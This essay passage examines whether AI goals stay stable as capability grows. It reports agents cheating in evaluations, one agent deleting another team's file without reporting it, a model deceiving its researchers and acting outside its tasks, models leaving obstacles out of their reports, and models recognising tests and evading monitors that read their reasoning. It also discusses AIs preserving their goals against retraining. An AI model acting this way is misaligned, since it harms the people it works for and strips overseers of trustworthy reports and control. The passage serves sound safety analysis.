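### Would a thin goal survive?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, gives a different reason to doubt the paperclip maximiser. It accepts that minds with bizarre goals are possible and that intelligence need not bring kindness, but argues that an AI able to reflect on and improve itself would not stay bound to a "thin" goal it happened to pick up in training.

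The essay's main argument is that such a goal takes extra work to keep. As the AI's understanding of physics changes, it must keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It must also reject changes to itself that would make it more capable but less devoted to the goal. A rival that wants intelligence for its own sake has neither burden, so competition should favour the rival. The essayist borrows the philosopher Nick Land's idea that selection turns means into ends, and that the ultimate end is intelligence, the means that improves all others. Human history provides some weak support, since humans evolved to find food and mates but went on to build the Large Hadron Collider.

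Yudkowsky and Soares also think that means can turn into ends. In their example, someone who has driven to the same supermarket a hundred times grows fond of the route, and misses it after moving to another city. But people can become attached to almost anything in this way, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to drift somewhere strange and unpredictable. They agree with the essay that an AI is unlikely to keep the exact goal its trainers had in mind, but disagree about whether its goals will drift in a particular direction.

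The standard reply to the essay is that a paperclip maximiser would seek intelligence as much as its rivals do, because intelligence leads to more paperclips. The essayist grants that it could, but expects that keeping the goal would slow it down and eventually let rivals catch up. How soon they would do so depends on how much the goal slows it and on any head start. For example, a paperclip maximiser might start one doubling of capability ahead of a rival but improve 1 per cent more slowly because of its goal. The rival would then need 100 doublings to catch up. If the maximiser were 10 per cent slower, the rival would need only 10.

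Davidson and Houlden assumed that software could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten, or about 20 to 53 doublings, before reaching its limits. Within that range, a disadvantage of less than about 2 per cent would be too small for the rival to overtake. The essay gives no estimate of the disadvantage. If it is small, an early lead matters far more than the choice of goal, and a thin goal could easily survive a fast takeoff.

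The essayist grants that an early lead might be decisive, and calls this "the real crux". An AI with a stupid goal might need to win only once, because it could then suppress all its rivals. The essayist answers that even a sole ruler has to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate new threats, all of which take intelligence. That is true, but the ruler could value intelligence only as a means of staying in power and making paperclips.

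Selection also doesn't always favour intelligence. One commenter on the essay pointed out that ants are very successful, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying agents might beat a few clever ones. The essayist replied that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That reply works for a direct conflict between humans and ants, but AI systems now compete mainly for customers. A model that cared more about its own intelligence than about its users' work would probably lose that competition if the users found out.

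The essayist says the argument would be weaker if increasingly capable models kept their training goals through major changes in how they understood the world, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursued intelligence. Even if the argument is right, it offers people little comfort, because a superintelligence that wanted more intelligence above everything else would have as much use for our land and electricity as one that wanted paperclips.

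### Passing goals to a successor

To last through an intelligence explosion, a goal has to survive reflection and pass from each system to the next. Bostrom thought a brain emulation might inherit motives from the person it copied, but a new model that an AI trains from scratch has no such original.

AI can already carry out the basic steps of building another AI. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI in a single prompt to train as large a language model as it could. It did so without further help, although the new model was much weaker than its maker. If the new model were stronger, its maker would have to give the right goals to something more capable than itself, which is the problem human developers already face.

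If each generation of AI improves on the last by 10 per cent, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, and small failures to pass on goals could add up. If goals have a 99 per cent chance of passing intact from each generation to the next, they have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving all 49 steps. With a 99.9 per cent chance at each step, that rises to about 95 per cent. The calculation assumes that no later system repairs an earlier mistake. An AI would have little reason to make such a repair if it was content with its goals.

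Many people who work on AI safety hope that AI will solve this problem by taking over alignment research, the work of giving AI the right goals. Conitzer considers full automation of that research almost a contradiction in terms, because people would first have to build the AI that does it and give that AI the right goals. This would be the last alignment work people did, and he doubts that they could do it well without knowing what sort of systems would follow.

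People could try to keep supervising the process, but it might move too fast, or later systems might think in concepts no human could follow. Conitzer compares people in this position to a dog whose owner is deciding whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park, but it can't give a useful opinion about the move.

Heylighen's hopes for language models also depend on how goals pass from one model to the next. If a model's good values come from human writing, its successors may keep them only while human writing remains a large part of their training. The influence of human writing could weaken if each generation learned more from earlier models' output and from computer-scored tasks. A model with humane values might prevent this by choosing its successor's training material carefully, but a model whose goal was titanium cubes would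 have just as much reason to preserve that goal in the same way.

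## 2025 and 2026: experiments on values in language models

Heylighen thinks a language model learns its values together with its knowledge. In the recipe for a paperclip seeker, the goal is a separate part that builders can swap without changing anything else. Researchers can compare both accounts with what happens when they retrain a real model. Their experiments are mainly relevant to the practical reading of orthogonality, because they examine which goals existing methods produce, not which goals could exist.

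### Retraining a model on insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took models that normally gave helpful and harmless answers and trained them further on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. Although the examples had nothing to do with ethics or the future of AI, the retrained models wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to people with ordinary problems. On a selected set of questions, GPT-4o gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time after the extra training and never before it. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programmers.

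Control models trained on secure code did not turn hostile, so extra programming practice was not the cause. Models trained on insecure code also did not turn hostile when the examples presented the code as educational, such as flawed programs for a teacher's security class. The flaws were much the same as in the original insecure code, but only the original examples implied that the assistant was harming someone who trusted it.

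One plausible explanation is that models learn from human writing which traits go together. People who secretly sabotage a stranger's program tend to be unpleasant in other ways, so a model can fit the examples by taking on an unpleasant character in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours another explanation, in which the narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. That would explain why a model stops refusing dangerous requests, but it is less obvious why it would make a model call for human enslavement when asked for its thoughts about people and machines.

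Emergent misalignment supports Heylighen in one respect. When the researchers changed one of the model's habits, many others changed too, so its values behaved more like parts of a character than separate settings. Someone who tried to give such a model one strange goal might therefore change much else by accident. But the result also counts against the idea that learning from human writing makes a model safe. A few thousand examples, far less text than the model first learned from, were enough to make a capable model act against the values in most of that earlier text.

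If the hostile models had become stupid, the experiment would support the critics who think that intelligence depends on human values. But the models could still write programs, and their hostile answers were not gibberish, because Betley and colleagues counted only answers that an AI judge rated as reasonably coherent. Coherence is a low standard for ability, so a fair test of whether a model can turn hostile without losing ability would compare its scores in mathematics, science and long practical tasks before and after the change. Even GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most of the selected questions, which a machine with a firm new goal of harming people would not do unless it was hiding the goal.

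Betley and colleagues chose their harmful examples deliberately, which a company would not do. But a model can learn to behave badly without such examples if it discovers during reinforcement learning that cheating earns a reward. An Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training later behaved badly in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. If so, the bundling of values is a practical problem for developers, because a fault in how one kind of task is scored could affect how a model behaves elsewhere.

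### Consistent preferences

A superintelligence that pursued one goal for years would need stable preferences, which Omohundro expected any sufficiently capable AI to develop. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs of such preferences by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They checked whether each model's choices fitted a single utility function, which gives each outcome a score for how desirable it is.

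A model fails the check if its preferences run in a circle, so that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, like Omohundro's driver between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Random choices among three outcomes produce a circle a quarter of the time, so passing once is weak evidence of consistent preferences. With ten outcomes, random choices across all 45 pairs have about a one in ten million chance of fitting a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that choices became more consistent as models became more capable, and that circles were rare in the largest models. They concluded that models form values their developers did not explicitly program, and that adjusting outward behaviour might not be enough to control them.

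Better understanding could explain much of the trend. A weak model may contradict itself because it misreads an option or loses track of what "400 fewer deaths" means. A stronger model reads both options correctly and answers more consistently, even if it cares no more about the outcomes. Similarly, a pupil who learns geography will rank countries by area more consistently without wanting any of them to be large. A better test of whether a model has goals would measure what it gives up, such as part of a limited budget, to get the outcomes it ranks highly.

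Even if a model's preferences guided its actions, they would not have to amount to one narrow goal. A single utility function can cover a shopper's consistent preferences among bread, books and a good night's sleep, or an AI's concern for people, knowledge and beauty in fixed proportions. As models became more consistent, they would be more like the youth coach who has settled how much winning counts and therefore has a reason to protect that balance. They would be more likely to preserve their goals, whether good or bad.

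### Villains and hot messes

*Utility Engineering* studies what models choose when asked, while *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) studies how they fail at tasks, and its findings suggest a different conclusion. The 2026 paper takes its name from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so a single goal describes them less well.

The study divides a model's error into two parts:

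error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose a kitchen timer set for 10 minutes always rings after 12. Its squared error is 4, all of it bias. A second timer rings after 8 minutes half the time and 12 the other half. Its squared error is also 4, but it rings after 10 minutes on average, so all of the error is variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* defines error-incoherence as variance's share of the total, which is 0 per cent for the first timer and 100 per cent for the second. An AI with a wrong goal would resemble the first timer, while failures of the second kind would be more like industrial accidents.

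Models became more incoherent in this sense the longer they reasoned or acted, even after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Larger models tended to make more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more consistent, and sometimes less. In a simplified setting built for the study, variance accounted for almost all of the error once models were large enough.

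*The Hot Mess of AI* gives some reason to doubt that a superintelligence would work steadily towards a harmful goal. A plan to take over the world might take a year. If an AI has a 2 per cent chance each day of losing track of the plan and doing something else, its chance of following it all year is about one in 1,600.

But if the AI's daily chance of abandoning the plan fell to 0.1 per cent, it would stick to the plan 69 per cent of the time. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to reduce that chance. Some agents already work for days on tasks their users give them, and their persistence doesn't depend on the task being a good one.

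Incoherence is also measured as a share of total error, so it can rise even as total error falls. Suppose a smaller model has a squared bias of 9, a larger model has a squared bias of 1, and both have a variance of 1. The larger model's total error is 2 rather than 10, but its incoherence is 50 per cent rather than 10. A company could reduce the remaining variance, though not the bias, by running the model many times and averaging the answers. This is harder with actions, since a company can't send many versions of an email and then average them.

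An agent that makes scattered mistakes may still have a goal. A tourist lost in Venice may take a different wrong turn every evening while trying to reach the same hotel. *The Hot Mess of AI* and *Utility Engineering* could therefore both be right, if models' preferences become steadier while their performance on long, difficult tasks remains erratic.

### Agents that cheat

Tests of cheating come closer to the question that divided Loosemore and Yudkowsky, whether a machine clever enough to understand what people want will act on it. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports cheating in all of its capability tests. In the cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, while staying within set limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested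 for cheating cheated*, AISI counted a shortcut to the goal as cheating if the rules banned it or it was outside the task's scope.

In 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6 per cent. These differences could easily be chance, so the three successive OpenAI models look about equally prone to cheating. CyberScoop reports that the researchers found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and suspected training methods instead. When a user challenged the models about breaking the rules, fewer than half of the replies called it wrong.

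In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a much wider range of results, for 20 models, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments and runs every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

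| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The difference between the two OpenAI models means little, since a handful of runs could reverse it, but the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

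Ignorance of the rules is an unlikely explanation for the cheating too. Some of it may have been careless, and the agent that deleted the file might not have checked who was using it. But in the comparison published with OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 95.3 per cent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, against 96.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A model that can do that can surely understand an instruction to leave the scoring program alone. Among current models, then, understanding a rule is largely separate from following it. That counts against Loosemore and against Pinker's view that working out what a speaker means is enough to prevent disaster.

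The models in the table differ in far more than intelligence. Their developers used different data, rewarded different things in training, and put different amounts of effort into catching and penalising cheats. The table therefore doesn't support the opposite conclusion, that intelligence brings honesty, even though models from two of the leading companies take the top places. A rich company can afford both a more capable model and more safety training, so the two would go together even if neither affected the other. Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of that range comes from ability and how much from changes in training.

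Greater ability can also lower a model's cheating rate without making it more honest, because a model that gets stuck less often has fewer occasions to cheat. Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on science questions but completed only 19.1 per cent of the tasks in a test of command-line work, while GPT-6 Astra completed 57.9 per cent. Tasks with no honest solution remove this advantage, because every model gets stuck on them.

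To isolate the effect of intelligence, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data, with the same rewards and safety training, and give them all impossible tasks. Even then, they would know the effect only for that combination of data, rewards and safety training.

### Three OpenAI models in three months

Comparing models from one company removes some of the differences between developers. OpenAI finished three versions of Astra, its most capable line, in the autumn of 2026, and they fit poorly with the view that values either improve or worsen as ability increases.

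| Model | Ability, compared with the model before | Behaviour, compared with the model before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, released in September | 59.3% against 53.6% on a test of professional work | Went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, against 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled in September | Expected to be much better, especially at working without help | Worse at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done |
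| GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November | 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the same test of professional work | About the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests |

The 48 per cent rate is for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The test grew out of an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model attacks something it has no permission to touch. OpenAI credits the fall from 48 per cent to zero to its research on alignment training. That is believable, because greater ability made no clear difference across the three earlier models that AISI tested, and is unlikely to have caused such a large drop in one step on its own.

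OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra about a month before its planned release because it judged the model too badly behaved to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, as the source for the two poor test results. OpenAI had trained Astra weeks after releasing its predecessor, which it called its most aligned model.

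Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the November model achieved its higher score at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent greatly reduced these omissions. The instructions are unlikely to have changed the model's values, so part of the problem was probably that it did not treat reporting obstacles as part of the job unless told to.

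Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes the flat scores as a sign of losing ground, because more capable models face harder situations and tests become more misleading over time. An optimist could say instead that the model improved at its work without becoming less trustworthy. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

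If a model gets better at recognising tests, its score can stay the same even when its behaviour has changed a lot. Suppose a model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 per cent when it doesn't, and it spots half of all tests. Its measured rate is 5.5 per cent. Suppose its successor spots 90 per cent of tests and also misbehaves in 1 per cent of those. If the successor also scores 5.5 per cent, it must misbehave 46 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. These figures are invented, and there is no evidence that anything so extreme has happened. But Gray Swan's results are open to the same doubt, because the model with the lowest cheating rate is the one that OpenAI found more aware of tests than its predecessor.

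### Beyond the range of the tests

Even if no model ever recognised a test, results for today's models could be misleading about a far more capable one, partly because tests can miss rare failures. If a model behaved perfectly in 475 runs, as many as AISI gave each model, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. At that rate, a company running a million similar tasks a day would have about 6,000 failures a day. People can usually repair the damage when a chatbot or a coding agent fails, but they might not be able to if the system could disable their defences, and a fast takeoff would leave them little time to try.

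The tests also can't put a model in the situation that matters most, where people can no longer stop it. In the paperclip story, the AI behaves well until it reaches that point. A model that values people and one that only expects correction would act alike as long as correction was likely. Researchers can simulate a model being too powerful to stop, but a more capable model is more likely to notice that the situation isn't real.

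Some of the alarming results may not carry over to future systems either. Shallow values may be why a little training can flip current models between helpful and hostile. A system that understood itself better might resist such training, as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, but that resistance would be welcome only if the system's values were good.

Future systems will also come from untried training methods, and AI systems will increasingly do the research that produces them. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which marks models that could speed up AI development. In the autumn of 2026, a few weeks and one new round of training separated a model that OpenAI called its most aligned from one that it refused to release. An intelligence explosion would involve many such rounds, and each could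 change a system's values as well as its abilities.
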